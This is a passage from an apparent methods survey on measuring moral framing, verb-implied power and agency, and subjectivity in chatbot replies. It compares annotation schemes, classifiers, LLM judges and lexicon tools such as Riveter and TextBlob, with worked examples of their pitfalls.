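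Trager and colleagues' Reddit corpus has 16,123 comments from 12 forums on US politics, French politics and everyday life. They trained 27 undergraduates for two months and kept the five best for most of the work. At least three annotators labelled each comment. Because moral language is rare, the researchers scored comments by their words to find those likely to contain it, and drew about half the sample from the top-scoring 5%. Even so, annotators judged 63% of the comments non-moral. The annotators were more liberal than average and from wealthier families, which may have affected what they recognised as an appeal to authority or purity.

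Agreement on Reddit depends on the statistic. Most values of kappa were low, so Trager and colleagues also report a version that adjusts for rare labels, called PABAK. For a yes-or-no label it comes to:

PABAK = 2 × raw agreement − 1

The two raters in the first section's example, who had a raw agreement of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.44, would have a PABAK of 0.80. PABAK gives raters a lot of credit for agreeing that a value is absent, so a high PABAK for sanctity on Reddit mainly reflects agreement on the many comments unrelated to sanctity.

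When annotators disagree, researchers also have to decide which texts count as moral. Nguyen and colleagues counted a foundation as present if even one annotator marked it. By that rule, 9.8% of the Reddit comments appeal to sanctity and 11.1% to loyalty. By the majority votes that Trager and colleagues report, the figures are 2.0% and 3.7%. (Nguyen and colleagues used an earlier, slightly larger release, but that can't explain much of the gap.)

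### Classifiers, and how they travel

Mformer is a set of five classifiers, one for each moral foundation. Nguyen and colleagues built them by training RoBERTa, the language model also used in the EPITOME empathy classifier, on 87,135 texts from Twitter, Reddit and news articles. They report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a random text that appeals to the foundation than to a random text that doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5, while Mformer scored 0.83 to 0.85 on held-out texts, better than all three dictionaries.

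Mformer was trained on labels that merge virtues and vices and don't record whether the writer accepts the value. It gave one of its highest loyalty scores on Reddit to a comment that begins "It's never unpatriotic to criticize the POTUS." The comment rejects a demand for loyalty, just as the new reply does. Mformer therefore detects which values a text is about, and a researcher who reads its scores as endorsement will sometimes get the writer's position backwards.

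*MoralBERT* (2024) describes similar classifiers, based on BERT and trained on posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook. A variant adapted to work across platforms did only marginally better on an unfamiliar platform. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports that performance tends to fall on new datasets, partly because the mix of values differs even between social media datasets.

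Trager and colleagues measured this loss by training BERT on one corpus and testing it on the other. The table gives F1 scores.

| Foundation | Trained and tested on Twitter | Trained on Reddit, tested on Twitter | Trained and tested on Reddit | Trained on Twitter, tested on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Loyalty | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Authority | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
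| Purity | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Every score drops, some by nearly half. Both corpora contain English social media posts labelled under closely related schemes, so scores could drop even further on chatbot replies. Trager and colleagues call the results encouraging because some of the performance carries over. But the results are also a reason for caution when using these classifiers for measurement, since the one trained on Twitter found only 23% of the loyalty comments on Reddit.

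Getting all of a text's labels right is harder still. *Exploring LLMs' Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions* (Greco, La Cava and colleagues, 2025) ran four tools on 80,700 texts that people had labelled with at least one foundation. MoralBERT matched the full set of human labels on 13.3% of the texts, ME2-BERT, a newer classifier designed to work across different kinds of text, on 13.0%, and MoralStrength, an older lexicon, on 1.5%. A tool that finds care but misses fairness fails this test, so the classifiers' error rate on any one value can be lower than 87%. Still, a tool's full moral profile of a single reply should not be treated as reliable.

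### Do language models miss moral content?

LLM judges are attractive for dialogue because they need no training data. The results of two 2025 studies by the same researchers seem to conflict on how well these judges work.

Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, compared several large language models with DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT that they had trained on the Twitter and Reddit corpora. The large language models missed much of the moral content. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, failed to flag 67.6% of the tweets labelled for loyalty, and its F1 was 0.43, against 0.70 for DeBERTa. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 again, along with DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, on both corpora and a set of news passages. This time the models missed 19.4% of moral content on average, while individual human annotators missed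 52.7%, but the models raised more false alarms (16.1% against 10.1%).

This is partly because the comparisons differ. A language model can miss less than a single annotator and still miss more than a classifier trained on many annotators' combined labels.

That can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4's own miss rate for loyalty on Twitter fell from 67.6% to 20.1%. The definition of a correct label changed too. In *The Moral Gap*, a foundation counts as present if any annotator marked it, which adds many doubtful cases. Suppose three people read each of 100 tweets. At least one marks loyalty in 30 tweets, and two or more mark it in only 10 of these. A model flags 9 of those 10, 2 of the 20 that only one person marked, and 3 of the remaining 70.

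| Rule for a correct label | Loyalty tweets | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any annotator marked it | 30 | 19 (63%) | 3 of 70 (4%) |
| A majority marked it | 10 | 1 (10%) | 5 of 90 (6%) |

The model's answers are the same in both rows, but one makes it look blind to loyalty and the other makes it look excellent.

*Beyond Human Judgment* uses a statistical consensus that falls between these rules. It estimates how often each annotator catches real cases and raises false alarms, then works out the most probable label for each text:

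probability that loyalty is present ∝ how common loyalty is × the probability of every annotator's answer if loyalty is present

The language model counts as one more annotator, so it helps decide the labels that it is tested against. Suppose loyalty is present in 10% of texts, and each of three people catches half of the real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others. One of them marks loyalty in a text and two don't. The calculation for the three people alone is:

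- Present: 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125
- Absent: 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0406

The probability of loyalty is 0.0125 / (0.0125 + 0.0406), or about 24%, so the consensus would be that loyalty is absent. If we add a model that catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 15% of the others, the consensus will match that model's label either way. The probability rises to about 62% if the model flags the text and falls to about 7% if it doesn't.

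This influence is strongest where texts have few human labels. The Twitter and Reddit corpora have between three and four per text, but the news passages average only 1.3. The low miss rates therefore somewhat overstate how well the models perform, especially on news.

The change of definition doesn't fully explain the different results. Claude's answers also changed, probably because of the prompt. The figures in *The Moral Gap* imply that Claude flagged about 16% of tweets for loyalty. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, it flagged 18.7% of the tweets without loyalty and 79.9% of those with it, so more than 18.7% overall. The prompt had already made a large difference in *The Moral Gap*, where a more elaborate one cut Claude's misses for sanctity on Twitter from 64.6% to 41.7% but raised its false alarms from 9.5% to 21.9%.

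To check whether the annotators were missing moral content, the researchers asked an independent expert to review posts in which the models had found much more of it. The expert sided with the models in most cases. This is useful evidence, but the review covered only posts selected for this kind of disagreement. One of the published examples is also debatable. No annotator marked a foundation on a comment that calls something "immoral and extremely disrespectful", but Claude marked all five, and justified sanctity on the ground that the comment treats a therapist's confidentiality as sacred. The comment is obviously moral, but much of it looks like thin morality, which none of the five labels covers.

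DeBERTa's advantage also depended on training data from the same platform. When Skórski and Landowska trained it on one platform and tested it on the other, its F1 for loyalty on Twitter fell from 0.70 to 0.54. On Reddit it scored 0.39, no better than Claude's 0.40. Researchers who study chatbots rarely have thousands of labelled replies to train on, so a prompted language model may do about as well as a ready-made classifier, and a newer model than these might do better. Researchers still have to check the model against human labels and decide how many annotators must mark a value for it to count. One annotator is enough if they want to know whether some users might hear an appeal to loyalty, but a majority is the better standard if they want to know whether most users would.

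### Labelling the assumptions behind a chatbot's reply

*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) was designed for dialogue. Ziems, Yu and colleagues put questions from Reddit to three chatbots of the time and kept 38,000 question-and-reply pairs with moral content. For each pair, three crowd workers wrote a "rule of thumb" that could explain why the reply seemed right or wrong. They recorded which of six foundations (including liberty) the rule draws on, how serious it would be to break it, how many people would accept it, and whether the reply agrees with it, which helps separate values the reply supports from those it rejects.

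One chatbot claimed to smoke marijuana to relax. Its reply agrees with the rule "It's okay to try recreational drugs", which draws on liberty, and disagrees with "Breaking the law is wrong", which draws on authority. Counting words related to each value would probably miss both, since the reply mentions neither freedom nor the law.

The same method separates the two replies about loyalty. Reply B agrees with the rule "You should put your family first" and the new reply disagrees, although both mention family. Reply A takes no position on the rule. A researcher who records agreement as well as the foundation can count how often a chatbot upholds loyalty and how often it argues against it.

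Foundation labels are hard to reproduce even for short, explicit rules. A classifier that read only the rule had an F1 of 75.3% for care, 62.7% for loyalty and 40.8% for sanctity. Human labellers did worse, at 57.3%, 48.2% and 30.8%, possibly because the classifier learned how the crowd labelled on average, while individuals differed from one another. Mformer's AUC on these rules was only 0.65 to 0.75, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute largely to inconsistent labels.

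Agreement is easier to detect, provided the tool is given the user's question. In *MoralDial*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on the corpus to judge whether a reply agrees with a rule, disagrees with it or does neither. It was right 78.4% of the time with the question and 72.8% without it. Ziems and colleagues show why the question matters with the reply "I discovered how much I love my sister", which is sweet on its own but not as an answer to a question about the speaker's latest romantic interest.

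The corpus is a limited guide to current chatbots because its replies come from much weaker models. Ziems and colleagues also kept only pairs containing words from a moral dictionary, so the corpus under-represents moral assumptions expressed without such words. Only about a quarter of the crowd workers leaned conservative. Even the best system for writing rules automatically produced an irrelevant rule nearly 28% of the time. A current language model would probably write better rules, but a researcher would have to check them.

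### Moral framing in what language models write

Most messages in ordinary conversation contain no moral words. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) counted moral words in group discussions, some of which included an AI teammate with a supportive or contrarian personality, and found none in about 71% of messages. Among the rest, care was the most common moral value in every kind of group, and it was slightly more common in groups with a contrarian AI than in groups without AI.

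Care often ranks highest in studies like this, but a care label may not indicate a moral appeal. Reply A would probably get one because it mentions hurt, although it makes no claim about what anyone ought to do. On a support bot's replies, a care score may largely measure sympathy, which an empathy tool already covers. Researchers can check how strongly the two scores correlate, and read replies with high care scores to see whether they invoke care as a reason.

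Language models can also change the moral tone of text they are given. Greco and colleagues had 12 open models revise, rewrite or continue texts, and used ME2-BERT to score the results. Revising and rewriting barely changed the overall strength of moral language. Continuing a text strengthened it considerably, and continuations of non-moral texts often showed signs of authority or loyalty. A writing assistant might therefore add moralizing to a neutral draft. But Greco and colleagues used only original texts on which ME2-BERT had matched the human labels perfectly, and people didn't label the machine-written versions, so some of the apparent increase could come from the classifier's errors on unfamiliar text.

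Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, measured models' moral verdicts and their wording separately. He asked 21 models to rate how wrong 116 short scenarios were, such as an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year, and compared the ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The gap was widest for loyalty.

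He then scored the models' explanations by how close their words were in meaning to the virtue and vice words for each foundation. Models from xAI used less language of care and fairness than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which broadly matched the differences in their ratings. Every model judged the same scenarios, so the choice of topic can't explain these differences. However, each scenario was written to violate one particular value, which makes the model likely to name it. When a user asks for advice about a sister and a boss who steals, the chatbot has to choose which value to appeal to.

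## Connotation frames: what verbs imply about power, agency and blame

The verb in a reply can imply blame. "You reported him" and "you ratted on him" can describe the same act, but only the second implies that the person was wrong to do it. A connotation frame records what a verb implies about the people in a sentence. *Connotation Frames* (Rashkin, Singh and Choi, 2015) introduced the idea with the example "x violated y". The table applies that analysis to Reply B, assuming that "betray" works like "violate".

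| Part of the frame | "x violated y" | "You betrayed your sister" |
|---|---|---|
| Writer's view | x is to blame and y is a victim | The user is to blame and the sister is a victim |
| Feelings between the two | y dislikes x | The sister resents the user |
| Effect | Something bad happened to y | Something bad happened to the sister |
| Value | y is worth something | The sister matters |
| Mental state | y is unhappy | The sister is upset |

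A full frame has nine labels, because most parts need one label for the verb's subject and another for its object. Each label is positive, negative or neutral. Rashkin and colleagues chose to ignore context, so a verb has the same frame in every sentence.

Sentiment describes a text, whereas a frame describes each person in it. "You betrayed your sister" and "Your sister shut you out" are both negative, but the first blames the user and the second blames the sister. The writer's view of a person is close to regard, except that it comes from the verb alone. (Some studies that use frames call this part "sentiment", which invites confusion.)

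### Power and agency

*Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap, Prasetio and colleagues, 2017) added two more frames. Power is the authority the subject has relative to the object. Someone who implores a tribunal to show mercy has less power than the tribunal, while someone who demands mercy has more. Agency is how decisive the subject seems and how able they seem to push their own story forward. "Determine" implies high agency, while "experience" and "wait" imply low agency.

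A reply can present the user as having agency without blaming them. Replies B and E ("Damn right you reported him") both present the user as someone who acted, but B calls the act a betrayal and E praises it. To detect blame, a researcher also needs to measure the writer's view of the user and the effect on the other person.

Sap and colleagues applied their frames to 772 film scripts with about 21,000 characters. In the scene descriptions, men were more often the subjects of verbs that imply high agency or power over someone, while women were more often the subjects of verbs that imply low agency. Adjusted for the amount of text, an increase of one standard deviation in high-agency verbs was associated with about 61% lower odds that the character was a woman. Sap and colleagues treat this as evidence that the frames work, because it matches earlier research on women in film. This is reasonable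 evidence, but asking viewers how powerful the characters seemed would have been a more direct test.

The characters' own lines showed similar differences, but for these Sap and colleagues counted verbs regardless of who the subject was. A woman who says "He dominates me" would score for using a powerful verb, although she is describing her own lack of power. A chatbot study that copied this method would measure each speaker's vocabulary, not who has power over whom.

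### How Riveter calculates a score

Antoniak and colleagues (2023), in *Riveter*, released a software package that scores people by the verbs around them. It works on English text in four steps:

1. A parser finds each verb and its subject and direct object.
2. Another program links names and pronouns that refer to the same person.
3. Riveter looks up each verb in a lexicon. For power, the more powerful party gets +1 and the other gets −1, or both get 0 if the verb implies equal power.
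4. Riveter averages each person's scores.

The invented story below has six verbs. The scores follow the power relations that Sap et al. and later researchers give for these verbs.

| Sentence | Maya | Mr Reed |
|---|---|---|
| Mr Reed dominated Maya. | −1 | +1 |
| He beckoned her over. | −1 | +1 |
| She hailed him as a genius. | −1 | +1 |
| Then she trapped him with a marked banknote. | +1 | −1 |
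| He implored her for mercy. | +1 | −1 |
| She demanded his resignation. | +1 | no score |
| **Average** | **0.00** | **+0.20** |

Mr Reed comes out slightly ahead, even though he has just lost his job to a woman he used to push around. This is partly because the object of "demanded" is his resignation, so the last sentence gives him no score. More importantly, an average doesn't reflect the order of the sentences. Maya's average is −1 over the first three sentences and +1 over the last three. In a long conversation, a researcher could score each stretch separately to see such reversals.

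The lexicon also favours subjects. Sap and colleagues' labels give the subject more power for 72.8% of verbs and the object more power for only 13.5%. Someone who is always the subject, with verbs drawn evenly from the list, would therefore average:

0.728 − 0.135 ≈ +0.59

Someone who is always the object would average −0.59. So a chatbot that begins most sentences with "you" will tend to give its users high power scores, whatever it advises them to do. A positive score means little by itself, and comparisons are safer between people who appear as subjects about equally often.

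Antoniak and colleagues checked Riveter on 85 stories written by GPT-3.5. Characters meant to be powerful had an average power score of 0.265, and the others averaged 0.0364. The difference is in the expected direction, and the positive score for the weaker characters is consistent with the lexicon's tendency to favour grammatical subjects.

If most verbs score +1 or −1, the standard error of an average over *n* verbs is roughly 1/√n. For a gap of 0.23 between two groups to be twice its standard error, each group needs about 150 scored verbs. A single chatbot reply may have one or two, so power scores suit large collections of replies much better than individual ones.

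### How far people agree about verbs

Rashkin and colleagues had crowd workers label 1,000 common verbs. Workers in a pilot had struggled with verbs shown on their own, so each verb appeared in five simple sentences, and three people judged each sentence. Agreement (alpha) averaged only 0.25. For the power and agency frames, three people judged each verb in a phrase such as "X rescued Y", which left out the characters' gender. Alpha was 0.34 for power and 0.27 for agency. All three values are far below the 0.68 that Vaugrante and Hagendorff found for toxicity.

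Sap and colleagues point out that annotators rarely gave opposite answers. If a middle label counts as agreeing with either extreme, agreement on power rises to 96%. But chance accounts for much of this. Two people who labelled verbs at random, at the lexicon's overall rates, would give opposite answers 2 × 0.728 × 0.135 ≈ 20% of the time, so they would agree on 80% by this measure.

Averaging several people's answers makes a label more reliable than any one person's. A standard formula estimates the reliability of an average of *k* ratings from the agreement *r* between individuals:

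reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If alpha is treated as *r*, three ratings give a reliability of about 0.61 for power and 0.53 for agency, while Rashkin and colleagues' 15 ratings give about 0.83. These rough estimates suggest that the power or agency label of any one verb is not very reliable. Across a large collection of text, errors in the labels will partly cancel out unless the annotators shared them.

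### Can language models replace the list?

A list covers only the verbs in it, so Rashkin and colleagues trained a model to predict the frames of unseen verbs from how people use them. The model got 68% of the labels right.

*Probing Power by Prompting* (Khanehzar, Cohn and colleagues, 2023) tested BERT and two related models. After a sentence such as "The crowd hails the leader", the model had to complete "The leader has ___ power than the crowd" with "more" or "less". Without extra training, the best macro-F1 was around 60%. After training on labelled verbs, the best model reached 79% on verbs it hadn't seen. Always choosing the more common answer would score 40%. The test was easier than real use because it left out verbs that imply equal power. Its correct answers also came from Sap and colleagues' lexicon, so the results show that a model can extend the lexicon, but not that it judges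 verbs better in context.

Context matters because the same verb can mean different things in different relationships. In *The Shape of Power*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) asked which of two characters has more power in a scene, a broader question than a verb frame covers. Two native speakers labelled each of 100 scenes from French and Egyptian films. The language models received the dialogue, a summary of the scene and a summary of the film so far. The table shows agreement about the difference in power, using a chance-corrected statistic that is more reliable than kappa when some labels are much more common than others.

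| Raters | French | Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and people | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 and people | 0.34 | 0.12 |

Even with plenty of context, a prompted model agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. The models also tended to label coercion as legitimate authority, which would be a serious fault in a tool that monitors companion apps for controlling behaviour. People find this distinction hard too. For example, in scenes about an abusive father, one annotator saw parental authority and the other saw coercion.

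### War in 20 languages

The largest recent application is to human writing. In *Framing War Across Languages*, Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026) used Riveter to study how Wikipedia describes wars. They collected 16,058 articles on 2,542 battles, from 158 wars since 1900, in 20 language editions. Riveter only works on English text, so they translated the other editions with Google Translate. They also translated the English articles into Spanish and back, so that all the texts had been machine-translated.

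Next they linked each person, place and army unit to a country. For battles that involved a country where people speak the edition's language, they compared the average scores for that country's side with those for the enemy.

| Edition | How it portrayed its own side, compared with the enemy |
|---|---|
| Japanese, Hebrew, Russian | More power and more agency |
| English | More agency |
| Arabic, Ukrainian, Vietnamese | Less power and less agency |

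Much of this ranking reflects who won rather than national pride. An accurate article has to say that the winning army captured towns and defeated its opponents. Across the 20 editions, the share of battles won correlated at 0.95 with the gap in power between the two sides.

Xia and Gomez-Zara still found differences after adjusting for the result of each battle and for how people had edited the article. The power gap was 0.34 points higher in Japanese articles than in English ones, and 0.26 points lower in Arabic ones. This is better evidence of framing, but a narrow victory and a rout both count as a win, even though an accurate account would use different verbs for each.

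Some of the scores also depend on what counts as power. In the Arabic edition, "condemn" was common in passages that gave the edition's own side high scores. In one, Sudan's foreign ministry condemned an incursion into its airspace. A reader might see that as weakness, since Sudan had failed to prevent the incursion.

The editions' accounts of other people's wars were much more alike, with similarity scores of 0.7 to 0.9. But these scores are for whole networks of the people and groups in each article, so they can't be compared directly with the gaps between a country and its enemy.

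Native speakers of English, Arabic, Japanese and Chinese each judged 50 of Riveter's results to check the method. Their agreement on power and agency did not differ significantly between languages, though it was less consistent for the writer's view. A second translation service gave comparable results. These checks make it less likely that translation caused the differences, but a modest bias could easily go undetected with only 50 results per language.

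### What goes wrong in conversation

Encyclopedia articles suit this method because they often describe one named party doing something to another. Chatbot replies are harder to analyze this way. The table shows what a program would do if it followed Riveter's basic steps without treating negation specially.

| Wording | Likely result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "You didn't betray your sister." | The same score as "You betrayed your sister" | The reply denies the betrayal |
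| "Your sister was betrayed." | No score | The harm disappears |
| "You crushed that interview." | The user has power over an interview | The verb is a metaphor for doing well |
| "She ghosted you." | No score if the list lacks "ghost" | The user has been hurt |
| "Call your sister." | No score for the user | The command has no stated subject |

Passives are a particular problem because they let a writer mention harm without saying who caused it. Riveter skips passives because it matches only the subjects and direct objects of active verbs. This can be fixed. *Moral Sparks in Social Media Narratives* (Xi and Singh, 2023) allowed for passives when extracting events from Reddit posts, though a program still can't identify who caused the harm if the sentence doesn't say.

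*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) excludes negated words from its counts of stereotyped language in children's stories. This avoids scoring those words wrongly but discards information. A chatbot that tells a user who feels guilty "You didn't betray your sister" is lifting blame, and a study of blame should count that.

Pronouns cause the most trouble in dialogue, because "I" and "you" swap meanings whenever the speaker changes. Suppose the user writes "I begged her to listen" and the chatbot answers "I admire you." If a program treats the exchange as one text, it may combine both uses of "I" into one person who begs and admires. The simplest remedy is to replace these pronouns before scoring. In the user's messages, "I" becomes the user and "you" becomes the chatbot, and the reverse applies in the chatbot's messages. Someone still has to check quoted speech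 ("She told me, 'I hate you'") and the general "you" in remarks like "You can't choose your family."

Riveter also sometimes makes mistakes with possessive phrases such as "her eyes", where a pronoun sits inside a longer phrase. "Your sister" has the same structure, so a similar mistake in Reply B could assign the sister's injury to the user, who is already scored as the betrayer.

Some replies contain little to score. In Reply A's "it hurts to lose her over this", the verb "lose" has an object but no stated subject, so the program would at most score the absent sister and ignore the user the reply is meant to comfort. "Family comes first" pressures the user without describing anything anyone did. Before comparing chatbots, researchers should report how many replies contained at least one scored verb, because the average for a chatbot that mostly describes feelings may come from a small and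 unusual part of its output.

Verb scores also don't capture power between the speakers. When a chatbot says "Call your sister", its authority comes from giving an order. For a similar reason, Sap and colleagues counted imperatives and hedges separately from verb frames. They found that male film characters used more imperatives and female characters hedged more.

### Stories and dialogue written by language models

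Few researchers have applied connotation frames to generated dialogue, and Antoniak and colleagues used their 85 stories to test Riveter, not to study GPT-3.5. Most work on power and agency in generated text uses other measures. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*, for instance, covers power as one aspect of how human and GPT stories portray characters. Chen et al. (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, examine who resolves the main conflict in stories about ageing.

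Muthukumarana and colleagues' study of bedtime stories shows why it matters which character does what. They asked 16 language models for stories for a daughter or a son and kept 62,873 stories. Stories for sons had 8.5% more words associated with agency and 6.7% fewer associated with communion, meaning warmth and connection to others. But the program counted words anywhere in a story, so "brave" counted the same whether it described the child or a dragon.

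Three people then compared 50 matched pairs of stories and agreed well with one another (alpha of 0.76 to 0.80 on the main questions). Their ratings correlated with the word counts at 0.67 for communion but only 0.25 for agency, which was not distinguishable from zero. An LLM judge's ratings matched the human ratings poorly, with a kappa between 0.18 and 0.36 on the four criteria with enough data. Muthukumarana and colleagues therefore treat their results as differences in vocabulary, not in what the characters do. Verb frames could in principle separate the dragon from the child, but someone would have to test them against the same kind of human ratings.

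Pronouns offer another way to study status in generated dialogue. Earlier research found that people of lower status say "I" more and people of higher status say "we" more. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) looks for this pattern in conversations between simulated people of unequal status working on a task together. With GPT-4.1, lower-status speakers said "I" about 40% more than higher-status speakers, who said "we" about 24% more. Qwen 2.5 7B showed almost no difference. The paper treats the strong effect in GPT models as a sign of realism, but a model could also exaggerate the human pattern. Counting pronouns doesn't require working out who "you" refers to, but it can't detect a betrayal.

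## Subjectivity: telling opinion and feeling from statements of fact

When a user talks about having reported their boss, the reply "You reported him" states something that other people could check, while "You were right to report him" adds an opinion, which makes it more subjective. Much of the research on subjectivity builds on the work of the computer scientist Janyce Wiebe, who used the term "private states" for things in a person's mind that others can't observe directly. For example, company records could show whether the user reported the boss, but only the user knows whether they regret it. Wiebe, Wilson and Cardie (2004), in *Annotating Expressions of Opinions and Emotions in Language*, include opinions, emotions, evaluations and speculation among private states. Wilson (2008), in *Fine-Grained Subjectivity and Sentiment Analysis*, defines subjectivity as the expression of private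 states in language.

### Sentiment, falsehood, bias and hedging

An opinion doesn't have to be positive or negative. "I think your sister will call by Friday" is subjective because it is a guess, but its wording is neutral. "The boss lost his job" is bad news for the boss, but it is a factual statement.

Objective statements can be false. "No company has a hotline for reporting theft" is false, but it counts as objective because someone could check it. A chatbot that invents facts in a dry, encyclopedic style can therefore get a very low subjectivity score.

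Bias can come from the choice of facts. If a chatbot lists five true drawbacks of reporting a boss and leaves out every benefit, each sentence is objective but the advice is slanted. Some definitions of subjectivity still include bias. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026), which describes software for checking news, uses such a definition, although its classifier scores one sentence at a time and so can't detect what an article left out.

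Hedging means signalling uncertainty, which is different from being subjective. "The hotline may be closed on Sundays" hedges a claim that anyone could check by calling. "That was disgraceful" is an opinion with no hedge. Hedging and subjectivity overlap because speculation, like opinion, is a private state, so two careful raters could reasonably disagree about whether the hotline sentence is subjective.

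### The subjectivity lexicon

The best-known word list for this purpose is the MPQA Subjectivity lexicon, which Theresa Wilson and colleagues published in 2005. According to *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation*, it has 2,718 positive and 4,912 negative words, taken from earlier lexicons and from a list that researchers had expanded automatically. Each entry also has a label, strong or weak, for how reliably the word signals subjectivity. The entry for "abate", for example, is weakly subjective and negative. But "The storm abated overnight" states a fact and is good news, so a program that only looks for listed words would wrongly label it subjective and negative.

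In *Annotating Opinions in the World Press* (2003), Wilson and Wiebe had people mark the expressions in news articles that conveyed private states, then used the marks to decide which sentences were subjective. Unlike a lexicon, this method lets a person judge whether a word is subjective in its context.

### How TextBlob reaches its score

According to its *API Reference*, TextBlob scores subjectivity from 0 (very objective) to 1 (very subjective). It uses the same word list as for its polarity score, but each word has a separate subjectivity rating.

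De Smedt and Daelemans, in *en-sentiment.xml*, rate "afraid" at 0.9 for subjectivity. They give "alcoholic" two ratings, 1.0 for a person addicted to alcohol and 0.0 for a drink that contains it. TextBlob doesn't work out which sense the writer means, so it uses the average, 0.5. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a drink is safe to have with their medication, and it answers, "I'm afraid that drink is alcoholic." TextBlob ignores the words that aren't on its list and averages the other two:

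subjectivity = (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.70

That score is high for a sentence that expresses no opinion or fear. "I'm afraid" is only a polite way to give bad news, and "alcoholic" is a fact about the drink. By comparison, "Simple is better than complex", an example in textblob-de's *Source code for textblob.blob*, is pure opinion and scores 0.42.

The scores also vary between opinions of the same kind. In an example from the publisher O'Reilly, saying "I love" a vegetable scores 0.6 and saying "I hate" it scores 0.9, though both are matters of taste. If two chatbots expressed the same number of preferences, the one with more dislikes could therefore seem more opinionated.

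*How to calculate sentiment value in TextBlob library?* explains that negating a word changes its polarity but not its subjectivity. This rule is sensible, since "not great" is as subjective as "great". But TextBlob's word list consists almost entirely of adjectives, so it tends to miss opinions conveyed by verbs. "You betrayed your sister" would probably get a subjectivity score of 0, which means fully objective.

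De Smedt and Daelemans report how accurately their list separates positive film reviews from negative ones, but give no accuracy for subjectivity. Conversational Featurizer's *Textblob Subjectivity*, a documentation page for conversation-analysis software, reverses the direction of TextBlob's scale, describing scores as running from −1 (extremely subjective) to 1 (extremely objective). Anyone who followed that description would take a score of 0.9 as a sign of near-perfect objectivity, when it actually indicates high subjectivity.

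### Sentence classifiers and the CheckThat! rules

Most recent classifiers learn from sentences in news articles. The main source of labelled data is the CheckThat! Lab, an annual competition in which research teams build tools for fact-checkers. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity* (Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition to include subjectivity. It had over 14,000 sentences in nine languages, many from articles on controversial topics, and teams had to label each one as subjective or objective.

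*AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), a paper by one of the teams, quotes the labelling rules. The subjective label covers personal opinions, sarcasm, exhortations, discriminatory language and figures of speech that convey an opinion. The objective label covers factual statements, factual conclusions, open-ended comments and other people's opinions that the writer only reports.

These rules differ from Wiebe's definition in ways that matter for chatbots. The table applies the rules and the definition to two of the sample replies and to two new sentences.

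| Sentence | Does it express a private state? | Likely label under the CheckThat! rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reply C: "Many companies have a hotline for reporting theft." | No | Objective |
| Reply A: "I'm so sorry. That sounds lonely, and it hurts to lose her over this." | Yes, sorrow and a judgment about the user's situation | Subjective for the second sentence, unclear for the first |
| "Your sister thinks you betrayed her." | Yes, but it is the sister's | Objective, because it reports someone else's opinion |
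| "Call your sister." | Not directly | Subjective, because it is an exhortation |

It is unclear whether "I'm so sorry" would count as subjective, because Ruggeri and colleagues' published examples include a Bulgarian sentence meaning "I felt stupid when I learned the facts" with the label "objective". If annotators generally treated statements of feeling this way, a classifier trained on their labels could count a chatbot's most emotional sentences as objective. Conversely, the rule about exhortations could make a support bot that only gives instructions ("Restart the router") seem highly subjective.

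Annotators also didn't apply the rule about reported opinions consistently. One Ukrainian example reports a vice-chancellor's belief that European regulation is failing and is labeled "subjective". But another quotes Donald Trump saying that Europe has a big problem with immigration and is labeled "objective".

### How well people and classifiers did

Teams could train their systems on Arabic, Bulgarian, English, German and Italian. Ruggeri and colleagues also tested the systems on four languages for which they had provided no training data. The table shows how well human raters agreed with each other (kappa or alpha, depending on the language) and the best team's macro-F1 (averaged over the two labels). Bulgarian had no new test set.

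| Language | Training data provided? | Human agreement | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Yes | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Italian | Yes | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| English | Yes | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Arabic | Yes | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Romanian | No | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Polish | No | One rater | 0.69 |
| Ukrainian | No | One rater | 0.64 |
| Greek | No | 0.36 | 0.51 |

The best scores average 0.79 for the languages with training data and 0.66 for those without. Part of this gap probably comes from differences between the languages. *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) points out that languages signal subjectivity in different ways, including verb forms and word order. But the test sentences also differed, and Romanian, which had no training data, did as well as English.

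In Greek, the winning team barely beat a program that calls every sentence objective, and seven of the 13 teams did worse than that program. Of the 284 Greek test sentences, 236 were objective, so the program would have an F1 of 0.91 for the objective label and 0 for the subjective label, giving a macro-F1 of about 0.45.

Human agreement is also low, even though the task sounds simple. Three native speakers labelled the German sentences and discussed every disagreement until they agreed, which should make the German labels more trustworthy than most. Two people labelled the Romanian sentences, with a kappa of only 0.30, and Ruggeri and colleagues don't explain how they settled the disagreements. A classifier's score of 0.81 against such labels is hard to interpret.

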